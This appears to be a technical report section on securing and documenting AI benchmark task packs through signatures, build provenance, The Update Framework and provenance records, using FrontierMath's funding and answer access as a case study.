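Many people who run AI models on their own computers download quantized versions, in which someone, often a third party, has stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. These are not the exact files that the developer signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such models. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization and be sure of getting identical bytes. The source files and calibration data were available for up to 148 of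 them, but the publishers hadn't recorded details of the build, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings.

The figure of zero overstates the problem, because GGUF has no field for these details and an outsider can sometimes guess them. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing compiler setting and quantization recipe for four repositories, then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Little information was missing, but without it a mismatch could mean either tampering or a different compiler.

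The third party's signature on the quantized file would only show who released it. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign an altered model as easily as a faithful copy. They recommend that the converter sign a list of every input, so that others can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

Benchmark conversions have the same gap. If an outside developer converts Quillmere-100 from Harbor's format to one that another framework can read, the files change and Quillmere's signature is no longer valid for them. The developer can sign the new pack, which lets an evaluator check who converted it but not whether the tasks still match Quillmere's.

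A useful conversion record would include the original pack's digest, the exact version of the conversion script, any changes the developer made by hand and the digest of the result. Anyone could then verify Quillmere's signature on the original, rerun the script and compare the output with the converted pack. This should be easier than repeating a quantization, because rearranging text files doesn't involve the rounding differences that Liu and Tsai found between processors. Signing the result again also takes little computing time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes repeated signing as a burden for models of a terabyte or more, but most task packs are far smaller.

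An exact rerun can't show that the new framework runs the tasks in the same way, so converters would still need Harbor's comparison of agent scores on the two versions. The other option is for Quillmere to inspect the converted pack and sign it. The evaluator would then have the original publisher's approval without rerunning anything, but the laboratory would have more work.

### Signed models, but few signed benchmarks

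Publishers already use OMS to sign models. According to CoSAI's paper, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalog since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported in July that verification during download was still a manual step. It also described an add-on for Kubernetes, which runs software on groups of servers. The add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts. A benchmark runner could likewise verify a task pack before running it.

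Dataset signing is still mostly a proposal. Maruseac and colleagues include datasets among the files that one OMS signature can cover, so a publisher can sign data along with a model. But Google (2025) and Sigstore both described extending the project to datasets as a future goal. CoSAI wrote that September that the same methods could apply to datasets "once the software components are in place". In research, *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore's signature structure to authenticate both datasets and models.

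As of October 2026, there appears to be no widely adopted scheme for signing task packs. Quillmere could sign its pack with the existing tool, but evaluators would have no standard place to look for the signature or the expected identity, and their benchmark software wouldn't check either one automatically. Harbor could fairly easily provide part of what's missing by displaying each organisation's signing identity in the registry, since its publishers already log in through GitHub. However, an evaluator who didn't already know Quillmere would be trusting the registry to have the right identity.

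## Recording how a pack was built and protecting the registry that serves it

In 2008 an intruder broke into a system Red Hat used to sign software and made it sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) explains that Red Hat believed its private key was safe, because nobody could extract it without physical access to custom hardware. But the signatures on the malicious versions were genuine, and Red Hat had no secure way to make its users' computers stop trusting them.

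Engineers who secure the software supply chain, the route from a program's developers to its users, want two records besides a signature. A record of the build shows how the publisher made the files, so users can spot files from an unexpected source even if the signature is valid. A signed list of what the registry currently offers lets a user's computer detect an old or withdrawn release. Quillmere-100 needs both because the signature on version 1.1 can't show whether the pack matches the laboratory's public repository, or whether Quillmere has since replaced that version.

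### Signed steps from source to pack

The in-toto project, whose Statement format OMS uses, also has a way to describe a whole production process, which *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) summarizes. A layout specifies the expected steps, and each step produces a signed record called a link, which gives the digests of the step's input and output files. Verification software compares the links with the layout to confirm that an authorized party carried out each step.

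Quillmere's layout might have three steps:

1. A reviewer reads the changed tasks and signs a link containing the digests of the task folders.
2. A release workflow packs the folders. Its link lists the folders as inputs and the archives and manifest as outputs.
3. A test machine replays the 100 reference solutions. Its link lists the archives as inputs and a results file as the output.

The layout can also require that the files entering each step match the ones that left the previous step. If an engineer edits the grader for task 37 after the review, the folder that reaches the workflow no longer has the digest that the reviewer signed, so verification fails even though every link has a valid signature. An ordinary signature on the finished pack would have verified. Checking against the layout also catches a skipped test, because its link is missing, but it can't catch a reviewer who signs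 without reading.

### How hard a build record is to forge

A build record is worth little if the person it should restrain can write it by hand. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades records by how hard they are to forge. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025, and it was still the current version on SLSA's website in June 2026. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

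| Level | What the level requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | The build platform generates a provenance record, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes, though anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates the record and signs it | Changes after the build. Forgery takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
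| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the publisher's build steps | Changes during the build. Forgery takes an exploit beyond most attackers |

From Level 2 upward, the build platform signs the record, not the publisher. An engineer at Quillmere who wanted to secretly add a doctored grader could sign the pack with the release account, but would also have to get the platform to sign a false record.

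Descriptions of SLSA go out of date quickly. McCann mentions a Level 4 that requires two-party review, but that level belongs to an older scheme. Version 1.0 replaced that scheme and narrowed SLSA to builds. Version 1.2 brought source code back in a separate Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage it. SLSA has also drafted a track for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds, but that track is not part of version 1.2.

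### A provenance record for version 1.1

If Quillmere builds its pack on GitHub's hosted machines, the provenance record might contain the following, written out in words:

- **Source.** The files came from the repository `quillmere/quillmere-100`, at the commit with this 40-character identifier.
- **Build workflow.** GitHub's build service followed the instructions in `release.yml`, from the same commit. The run started when an engineer added the tag `v1.1`.
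- **Other inputs.** The workflow used a packing program and downloaded a file of sample invoices. The record gives a digest for each.
- **Container image.** All 100 tasks start from the base image with this digest.
- **Output.** The run produced the manifest of Quillmere-100 version 1.1, which has the digest *D*.

The evaluator verifies the platform's signature, checks that *D* matches the downloaded manifest, and then compares the repository and workflow with the expected ones. As with a signing identity, the evaluator must learn which ones to expect from a trustworthy source.

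This check would catch a common accident, in which an engineer builds the pack on a laptop with an uncommitted experimental change in one grader, then uploads it. No commit matches those files, so the pack has no valid record. The check would also stop an attacker who steals Quillmere's registry login and uploads a doctored pack, because at Level 3 the attacker would also have to break the build process.

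A thief who can change Quillmere's repository has an easier time, because the workflow will pack the malicious commit and the provenance record will describe it accurately. The Source Track addresses this by giving users evidence of how a revision came about, but the repository's owner decides what process to require. If Quillmere lets an engineer approve their own changes, an attestation can only show that the engineer did so.

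The workflow can also be compromised. Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, that stole cloud passwords and other secrets. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the attack to a compromised dependency in the project's build pipeline and uses it to show that a legitimate build system can put valid signatures on malicious output. In their view, attestation means that users have to trust whoever attests to the file rather than the file itself.

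Reproducible builds remove the need for some of that trust. A build is reproducible if the same source and build environment always give identical bytes, so an independent party can repeat it and compare digests. If Quillmere's packing script standardizes file order and timestamps, a second laboratory can run it on the same commit and should also get *D*. A match shows that the pack came from the public source, whatever happened on GitHub's machines. SLSA allows Level 2 provenance to be based on a later reproducible build.

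For the scripts and instructions in a task pack, this is probably a better check than build provenance, and it takes little effort. An evaluator could even compare the downloaded folder with the repository line by line, which is impossible with a compiled program. Malka and colleagues found that rebuilding a container image from the same Dockerfile rarely installs the same software versions, so for the base image an evaluator would need the pinned digest and a signed record of how the image was built.

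### Work that nobody can rebuild

The provenance record starts from a commit, after Quillmere has done most of the work of making the benchmark. By then somebody has invented each bookkeeping bug, written the instruction and decided which totals are right, and no command can repeat those decisions.

Labeling has the same difficulty. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a labeled dataset depends on the version of the labeling instructions, the labelers and the rule for settling disagreements. Quillmere could record all three and sign the record. But a second team that followed the same instructions would choose some different labels, and the difference wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

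Items written by an AI model are more like the output of a build, since a program produced them from a prompt. Quillmere can record the model's name, the prompt, the settings and a digest of the raw text. But rerunning the prompt will usually give different text, because models choose words partly at random. A company that hosts the model may also have changed or retired it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe operators with applications built on a hosted model who couldn't return to the earlier version after an update.

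Their proposal for AI training also suits benchmarks. It separates steps that others can repeat, which digests can check, from steps that nobody can repeat, which need attestations. For Quillmere-100, anyone could rerun the packing, format conversion and removal of duplicates. The people who wrote, labeled or generated the items would sign statements about what they did.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform from Ghent University that records the unrepeatable step, model training, as it happens. Users submit a dataset, a model and training settings. The platform trains the model, computes digests of all inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto link with its own key. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

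The prototype shows that producing such records can add little overhead, at least for small jobs on one machine. However, the guarantee depends on preventing users from running their own code, since they might use it to falsify the record. The platform also supports only a few kinds of training, and it accepts a poisoned dataset if the format is valid. A similar service for benchmarks could attest that annotators entered certain answers on a certain day even if those answers were wrong.

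*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate at the receiving end that would check an incoming model's signature, provenance and file format, then allow it, block it or hold it for a person to inspect. A benchmark runner could handle task packs the same way. The paper gives a design and a plan for testing it but no results, so nobody knows how much work the held files would create.

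### Releases tied to a workflow on npm and PyPI

Large software registries already use build attestations in ordinary releases. According to McCann, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, introduced them in 2023, and PyPI did so in 2024. Both use Sigstore's keyless method to sign a statement that ties the package's digest to the release workflow. Users can then check which repository and workflow a release came from without getting a key from the developer.

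Quillmere could publish from `release.yml` in the same way, so an engineer would no longer need to upload anything by hand. Harbor would have to accept the attestation, store it beside the pack and show it to evaluators.

One gap is that a signature doesn't show which registry the user got the file from. McCann observes that if a developer uploads the same signed package to two registries, both copies carry identical signatures. Attackers can exploit confusion between registries. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had uploaded packages to public registries under names that companies used privately, with higher version numbers. Some companies' software selected the public package because its version number was higher. This worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

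An evaluation team that keeps its own packs in a private registry and fetches others from a public one could make the same mistake. McCann proposes that each registry countersign what it distributes, and that users pin the key of the registry they trust for each publisher's name. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, has offered countersignatures since 2019, but its installer doesn't require them by default. McCann's design assumes that nobody steals a key or breaks into the private registry's server, so protecting against those events needs a different design.

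### How The Update Framework divides authority

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. All ten had weaknesses that a malicious server could exploit. Some verified a signature on each package but had no signed list of what the repository contained. An attacker running a mirror, a public copy of the repository, could offer them an old package with a known security hole, and its signature would still be valid. The researchers used false credentials to apply to run official mirrors for five Linux distributions, and all five accepted them.

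Two of those researchers went on to design The Update Framework (TUF) with colleagues. TUF protects a repository with several small signed files, each the responsibility of a separate role. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles:

- The **root** role signs a list of the keys that count for every other role. Users' software comes with trusted root keys, and the registry should keep the private halves offline.
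- The **targets** role signs the names, sizes and digests of the files on offer. It can delegate part of this job. A registry could declare that only Quillmere's keys count for anything under `quillmere/`.
- The **snapshot** role signs a list of the current version of every targets file, including those of delegated publishers. The 2010 paper called this the release role.
- The **timestamp** role signs a short note identifying the current snapshot. An automated process signs a new note at regular intervals, so its key has to stay online.

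Each of these files has an expiration date. The user's software, or client, first downloads the timestamp note. If the note identifies a new snapshot, the client downloads it, then any targets files that have changed, and finally the pack. At each step it checks the signatures and the expiration date, and it rejects any file older than the copy it last downloaded.

The design gives the least power to the key most likely to be stolen. According to Samuel and colleagues, an attacker must control the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles together, or else the root role, to deliver malicious files. But the protection is weaker if the registry automatically includes every publisher upload in its next snapshot, because a thief could then deliver malicious files with Quillmere's targets keys alone.

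TUF also prevents the substitution that signatures alone allow. Its targets file ties the name "Quillmere-100 version 1.1" to one digest, so a server can't deliver version 1.0 under that name.

A prototype for PyPI, which had just over 8,000 libraries at the time, gave each library its own delegated role. The snapshot file was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and changed whenever anyone published. At the same size per role, the snapshot file for a task registry with 500 packs would be less than 100 kilobytes.

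### A rollback, a freeze and a mix-and-match attack

In this example, a task registry uses TUF and issues timestamp notes that expire after a day. An intruder controls the download server but has none of the registry's keys. TUF's *Security* page describes the attacks below for software, but each has a benchmark equivalent.

In a rollback attack, the intruder presents old files as current. For example, an evaluator who used version 1.1 last week requests `latest`, and the intruder replies with last month's signed files, in which `latest` still pointed to version 1.0 with its overly strict graders. The client rejects the timestamp note because it has seen a newer one. An intruder who had also stolen the timestamp key could sign a fresh note for the old snapshot, but the client would reject the snapshot for the same reason. A first-time user's client has no earlier copy to compare, so it depends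 on the expiration date of the timestamp note, or of the snapshot if the intruder has the timestamp key.

A freeze attack keeps the evaluator from seeing new releases. On Monday the client sees that version 1.1 is current. On Tuesday Quillmere discovers that version 1.1 lets agents read the answers, and it publishes version 1.2. The intruder continues to serve Monday's files, which pass the rollback check because they are no older than what the client last saw. By Wednesday Monday's timestamp note has expired, and the client warns that it can't confirm which version is current. This exposes the attack, but the evaluator still doesn't have version 1.2. With a stolen timestamp key, the intruder could prolong the freeze until the snapshot or another signed file expired.

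A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that never belonged together. Quillmere's manifest prevents this inside one pack, but a task may depend on another publisher's pack. Suppose some Quillmere tasks use exchange rates from a second laboratory's pack, and both laboratories update their packs on the same day. The intruder gives a first-time evaluator the new tasks with the old rates, so the graders mark correct totals as wrong. Both publishers' signatures are valid, but the snapshot role stops the attack because no signed snapshot lists those two versions together.

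Pinning every pack by digest protects an evaluator from rollback and mix-and-match attacks, with or without TUF. TUF mainly helps people who request `latest`, and people with a pinned version who want to know whether the publisher has replaced it.

Engineers disagree about whether the timestamp role is worthwhile. The Sigstore blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design and describes the threat behind it as narrow. This objection is stronger for benchmarks than for operating systems. In *Attacks on Package Managers*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues give the example of a mirror that keeps a computer on an insecure version of OpenSSL, which protects internet connections. An outdated benchmark usually produces a misleading score rather than a security hole. And if the registry's automatic signing breaks down over a weekend,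 every honest user's client will start refusing its files. A small registry could reasonably let its notes last a week, though this would allow a longer freeze.

### Two keys out of three

TUF lets each role require several signatures. In a (*t*, *n*) threshold scheme, *n* people hold keys and a file needs valid signatures from at least *t* of them. Quillmere could give keys to its engineer, its data manager and its director, and ask the registry to require signatures from any two of them.

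If a thief copies the engineer's key and signs a targets file for a doctored pack, the client rejects the file because it has only one of the two required signatures. Signing twice with the same key doesn't help, because TUF counts each key once. The data manager and the director can still sign releases. The registry then signs a new delegation that replaces the engineer's key, after which signatures from the stolen key no longer count.

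A scheme that requires *t* of *n* keys survives the theft of *t* − 1 keys and the loss of *n* − *t*. With two out of three, Quillmere can cope with one stolen or lost key. Samuel and colleagues suggest that even a small project could manage two out of two, but then one broken disk would stop all releases until the registry approved a new key.

If each key has an independent chance *p* of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 5%, that is about 0.7%, a seventh of the risk with a single key. The 5% is invented, and Samuel and colleagues warn that nobody can measure such probabilities well. The assumption of independence matters more, because a small benchmark team may well keep all three keys on the same laptop, where they are about as safe as one key.

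A threshold for Quillmere's keys also doesn't protect against the registry, whose root keys can assign the name `quillmere` to somebody else. A public log would at least make unannounced changes visible. The log McCann describes for the programming language Go records the expected digest of every published version. Clients compare their downloads with the log, so nobody can replace a published version unnoticed. A similar log of task packs would reveal whether a tag such as `v1.0` had moved.

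### Withdrawing a bad version

A publisher will eventually need to revoke a key or a delegation. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had to replace its signing key in 2008 after an intruder reached the server that held it. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora distributed the new key in a package signed with the old one, so a thief with the old key could have distributed a false replacement the same way. With TUF, the root role can announce new keys for the other roles, and a role can revoke a delegation by signing a new file that omits it.

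Single releases need a gentler method. On PyPI, a maintainer can "yank" a release, after which the installer skips it unless the user requests that exact version. On npm, a maintainer can deprecate a version, and people who install it see a warning.

Withdrawing a benchmark pack is awkward because careful evaluators request exact versions. Someone checking a published score needs the faulty version 1.1, including its answers. Someone starting a new test should not use it, but both may have pinned the same digest. Deleting the pack would prevent the first evaluator from checking the score, while leaving it unmarked would give the second no warning that it is faulty.

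TUF could solve this because it lets a publisher attach extra information to each file in the signed list. Quillmere could keep version 1.1 available and mark it as withdrawn, with the reason "agents can read the answers". Benchmark software could then refuse to start a new run with that version unless the evaluator overrode the warning. A freeze attack could hide the notice for a while, which is perhaps the best reason to use timestamps in a task registry.

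Published scores are harder to correct than a faulty program on a user's computer, which an update can replace. Quillmere would have to find the evaluators who used version 1.1 and ask them to regrade or rerun their tests.

### What a task registry could reuse

| Method or problem | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TUF's roles, delegation and expiration dates | Unchanged | TUF works with any kind of file |
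| Threshold signatures | Unchanged | The scheme depends on who holds the keys, not on what they sign |
| Workflow attestations and SLSA's build levels | Unchanged for packing | A hosted workflow can pack tasks as it packs software |
| in-toto layouts | Needs adapting | The layout needs steps for reviewing tasks and replaying reference solutions |
| Reproducible builds | Needs adapting | Text files are easy to repack identically, but container images need pinned digests |
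| Preference for the newest version | Needs adapting | Evaluators often need an old version to compare scores |
| Withdrawal of releases | Needs adapting | A faulty version should stay available with a signed warning |
| Writing and labeling by people | No counterpart | Nobody can rerun the work, so evaluators have to rely on signed statements |
| Items generated by an AI model | No counterpart | A rerun usually gives different text, and the model may no longer be available |
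| Scores published from a faulty version | No counterpart | Withdrawing a pack doesn't correct the results that people reported with it |

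## Describing what a task measures and where it came from

Many researchers never run a benchmark's original files. They write their own version from a paper's description and get a different score. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Belz and colleagues of attempts to repeat published results in language processing. Only 14% of the repeated scores exactly matched the originals, and the others often differed because the original work hadn't specified the test conditions.

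The best argument for putting structured description ahead of cryptography is that a missing prompt or setting can spoil a comparison even if nobody has altered a file. Buchanan and colleagues ran one model in two harnesses and got scores about 20 points apart. A signature on the tasks would have verified both times, and only a description of each run could explain the gap.

The 14% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a score that is off by a tenth of a point counts as a mismatch. The argument is also stronger for papers than for task packs, because a pack already contains its instructions, data and grader. But a pack doesn't show which model version, settings and harness the evaluator used, and it may lack an explanation of what its author meant to measure.

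### How Croissant Tasks describes a benchmark

Croissant is a metadata format for machine-learning datasets that Hugging Face and Kaggle, two large hosts of such data, have adopted. In May 2026 Benjelloun and colleagues proposed extending it to tasks. A Croissant Tasks file is structured text that both people and software can read, and its terms link to shared definitions on the web. It has six core properties:

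| Property | What it describes | Possible entry for Quillmere-100 |
|---|---|---|
| `input` | The data that the task uses | Broken bookkeeping programs and sample invoices |
| `output` | The data that the task produces | Repaired programs |
| `implementation` | The model, system or code that does the task | The AI agent under test |
| `execution` | The computing environment and settings | The base image, time limits and model settings |
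| `evaluation` | The metrics and their values | The share of programs that give the right totals |
| `subTask` | The parts of a larger task | The 100 individual tasks |

The format separates a `TaskProblem` from a `TaskSolution`. In the problem file, Quillmere would fill in the parts it supplies and leave placeholders, called Specs, for the rest. An evaluator would publish a solution file that links back to the problem and fills the placeholders with the agent's name, the settings and the score of 62%.

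Software can then check that a solution meets the problem's stated requirements. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the example problem file requires each answer to be a letter from A to D. This check covers only form, so a solution file would still pass if the evaluator typed a score of 92% instead of 62%.

Benjelloun and colleagues want these files to support "conceptual reproducibility", in which a claim is tested with a new implementation written from the description. They contrast this with technical replication, in which the original code is run in an identical environment.

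A new implementation can expose mistakes that an exact replay would repeat, such as the overly strict rounding in version 1.0 of Quillmere-100. If the task description says that totals must be right to the nearest cent, a second laboratory that writes its own graders from that description would accept repairs that the original graders reject, and report a higher score. The two laboratories would have a reason to compare graders, although the scores alone wouldn't show which laboratory had made the mistake.

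This works only if the description includes the rounding rule. The format has a place for metric names, but the instructions Benjelloun and colleagues wrote for AI agents put detailed scoring rules in separate documents when the format can't express them. The MMLU example also identifies its dataset only by a web address, so anyone who needs the exact data would still have to pin it.

### Experiments on five benchmark papers

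Benjelloun and colleagues tested the format on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The benchmarks cover missing text (AbsenceBench), reasoning about code (CoRe), medical image sequences (MedSG-Bench), brain scans (NOVA) and safety facts (SAGE-Eval).

In the first experiment, an AI agent read each paper and wrote a Croissant Tasks file. Software checked the file's form, and human experts compared its contents with the paper. In the second experiment, a coding agent built a working version of each benchmark, once from the paper and once from the Croissant Tasks file. The researchers monitored its web access to stop it from fetching the original code, and people could give it up to three guiding prompts. Experts then counted how many of each benchmark's metrics the agent implemented correctly.

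| Result (%) | AbsenceBench | CoRe | MedSG-Bench | NOVA | SAGE-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields captured in the Croissant Tasks file | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 |
| Metrics correct, working from that file | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85.7 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Metrics correct, working from the paper | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 90 |

On CoRe, the first agent missed three settings that appear within four sentences on page 30 of a 55-page paper. A later run found all three, which shows that the format can record them.

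The advantage of the structured file in the second experiment comes entirely from one benchmark, NOVA, so the evidence for it is thin. The agent got 12 of 14 metrics right there instead of 7. Benjelloun and colleagues also conclude that the files alone were enough for automated reproduction, but their appendix doesn't support this. On NOVA, a person explained how to calculate several metrics. On MedSG-Bench, the agent needed settings from the original evaluation script. On SAGE-Eval, an AI model grades the answers, and the examples in its grading prompt were available only in the original code repository. The original code therefore mattered in at least two of the five cases.

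Correct metrics didn't guarantee similar scores either. One part of AbsenceBench asks a model to find lines missing from code changes. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms, was 23% for the version built from the Croissant Tasks file and 45% for the version built from the paper. The paper's prompt directed the model to the changed lines. The other version used a more general prompt, and the model suggested about twice as many lines per example.

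A more complete description sometimes produced a result further from the published one. On CoRe, the agent that worked from the paper applied the paper's limit of 2,048 output tokens (pieces of text). The model's F1 was 80%, and 15 of its 489 responses were invalid, probably because its hidden reasoning used up the limit in some cases. The other agent was not given the limit and scored 95%. The published figure was 92%, from an earlier snapshot of the model and a larger set of questions.

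The largest gap was on one NOVA metric. The paper reported 5.3%, while both new versions gave almost 90%. The experts judged both implementations correct. The model had changed, but the original script may also have had an error, or the paper's description may have been ambiguous.

These gaps are evidence that small, unstated details can change a score substantially. They are also a reason not to replace the original code with a description, since the missing detail was sometimes only in the code. Quillmere would do best to publish a description alongside its pinned pack.

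Benjelloun and colleagues present the experiments as a feasibility test. They expect researchers to need better editing tools, and probably conference mandates, before the format becomes standard. They also think benchmarks with fixed data and scoring are relatively easy to describe. Tasks like Quillmere's, in which an agent works through many steps inside a container, would probably be harder.

### A minimum provenance record

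The six core properties describe a test but not the people behind it. A provenance record for Quillmere-100 could cover that history in eight fields, shown below with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for version 1.1 | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two engineers wrote the tasks, and an accountant worked out the totals | The three people named |
| Data sources and licences | The invoices come from a public archive under an open licence | The archive, or anyone who compares the files and reads the licence |
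| Human or model authorship | People wrote 70 instructions, and a named AI model drafted 30 | The authors, and perhaps the model's host if it kept logs |
| Review history | A third engineer checked every task, and an outside accountant checked 20 | The two reviewers |
| Known defects | Six graders in version 1.0 reject correct totals because of rounding | Anyone who runs those graders on sample totals |
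| Changes | Version 1.1 replaces the six graders | Anyone with both manifests |
| Funders | An accounting-software company paid for 40 tasks | The company |
| Who has seen the answers | Staff, reviewers and the funder before release, and potentially anyone since | Each party can confirm its own access, but nobody can confirm that the list is complete |

Outsiders can check the defects and changes for themselves. Most of the other entries depend on people who took part.

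The record should distinguish "none" from "unknown" and "confidential". Otherwise a reader may take a blank funder field to mean that nobody paid. Someone who reconstructs the record of an old benchmark should also mark which entries are guesses. Benjelloun and colleagues instruct the agent that reads papers to do this by listing stated and inferred details separately.

The last field needs dates as well as names. Quillmere-100 includes its reference solutions, so a model trained on data collected after the release may have learned from them. Training data collected earlier is less likely to contain them, unless the model's developer had access before the release.

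### FrontierMath's funding and access to its answers

The FrontierMath controversy shows why readers need the last two fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

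OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to say so publicly and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though Epoch could have told them.

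Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. He was replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it tested o3 on the held-back problems.

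None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. But readers who saw the record score couldn't tell that the company reporting it owned the test and had most of the solutions. If Epoch had signed every file, the signatures would have verified, but readers still wouldn't have known this. With a field listing who had seen the answers, they would have known to treat OpenAI's scores with more caution than those of its competitors.

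The held-back problems are a partial remedy. If a model does much worse on them than on the rest, its developer may have used the solutions it had to the rest. But 50 problems are too few to detect small differences reliably. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by chance. OpenAI also has the problem statements, so in principle it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

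Epoch AI acknowledged in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's sole access "has diminished confidence" in results for OpenAI's models. It committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equitable access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. It also gives the full prompt, the token limits and a log of corrected and removed problems, so it covers several fields of the minimum record and many of the settings another evaluator would need.

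A required funder field wouldn't have overridden Epoch's contract, but an entry of "confidential" might have led mathematicians and readers to ask, before the first scores appeared, who was paying.

### Fields that software uses and fields it only carries

AgentV is a framework for testing AI agents. Its *Benchmark Provenance* sorts a benchmark's fields by whether the software acts on them. AgentV uses the operational fields to fetch code, set up the workspace, build the prompt and run the graders. It carries the informational fields along without acting on them. These include the benchmark's version and licence, and a metadata section for each test.

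In one of AgentV's examples, the same commit appears in both kinds of field. The workspace settings determine which commit AgentV fetches, while `source_commit` in the metadata is for auditors. If the author updates only the workspace settings, the agent will work on the new code while the metadata still lists the old commit. AgentV doesn't interpret `source_commit`, so it won't detect the mismatch. A short script could compare the two fields before each run.

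An informational field can also start to affect how a task runs. Another metadata field in the example names a patch (a file of code changes). A setup script reads that field and applies the patch before the agent starts, so anyone who edits the field can change the task. Publishers should therefore include metadata in the signed manifest, even if most of it looks like commentary.

Carried fields still help investigators. For a question generated from a larger dataset, AgentV's example records the repository, commit, file and row number (42). If the expected answer looks wrong, an auditor can go straight to that row in the source file.

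Quillmere's record would be more useful if benchmark software used the list of who has seen the answers. Before printing a score, the software could check whether the model's developer is on the list and, if so, add a warning. This rule would have added a warning to every OpenAI result on FrontierMath.

### Dataset records in SPDX and CycloneDX

Quillmere could use an existing format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX, for part of its record. Both are standards for a bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a product. They began with software and now cover datasets too.

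SPDX's *Dataset* profile, in version 3.0.1, describes a dataset's preparation, characteristics and access methods. It requires each dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which the supplier states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. Recording both makes disagreements visible, and a benchmark record could treat authorship the same way. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists provenance among the additions to the existing profiles.

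CycloneDX is better suited to recording who is responsible for data. Its *AI Models and Model Cards* treats a dataset as a component with a publisher, a location and a classification such as "public", and lets a model's record refer to it. The HexDocs documentation for a CycloneDX software library also lists fields for a dataset's owners, stewards and custodians. CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*.

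Either format could hold Quillmere's data sources and licences. Neither appears to have a dedicated field for listing people who have seen a test's answers, so the laboratory would have to add one, and other publishers might name it differently.

### False records with valid signatures

A publisher can lie in any of these fields. If Quillmere falsely writes "none" under funders and signs the record, the signature will still verify, but the false statement can be attributed to Quillmere. Being identified may deter an established laboratory with a reputation to protect, but it won't do much to stop someone who publishes one pack under a new name and disappears.

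A false claim is more dangerous in some fields of the record than in others. Anyone can test a claim about how the pack behaves. If the record says that graders accept totals rounded to the nearest cent, an evaluator can submit such a total and see whether it is accepted. A claim about the past, such as who paid for the pack, is harder to test because the files would be the same whoever had paid.

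Quillmere could ask the other party to sign claims about the past too. The accounting-software company could sign a statement that it paid for 40 tasks and received the answers, and each reviewer could sign for the tasks they checked. Quillmere then couldn't invent an outside review without forging the reviewer's signature or finding an accomplice.

Extra signatures don't fix omissions. If the record leaves out a funder, software won't check for that funder's signature. Epoch and OpenAI both knew about the FrontierMath funding, but their contract barred Epoch from announcing it without permission. Readers can learn of an omitted funder only if someone who knows about the payment is free to disclose it.

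## Proving which tasks were run, including secret ones

Even if Quillmere signs and documents its pack well, readers of a 62% score still have to trust the evaluator, who can misuse or misreport an authentic pack.

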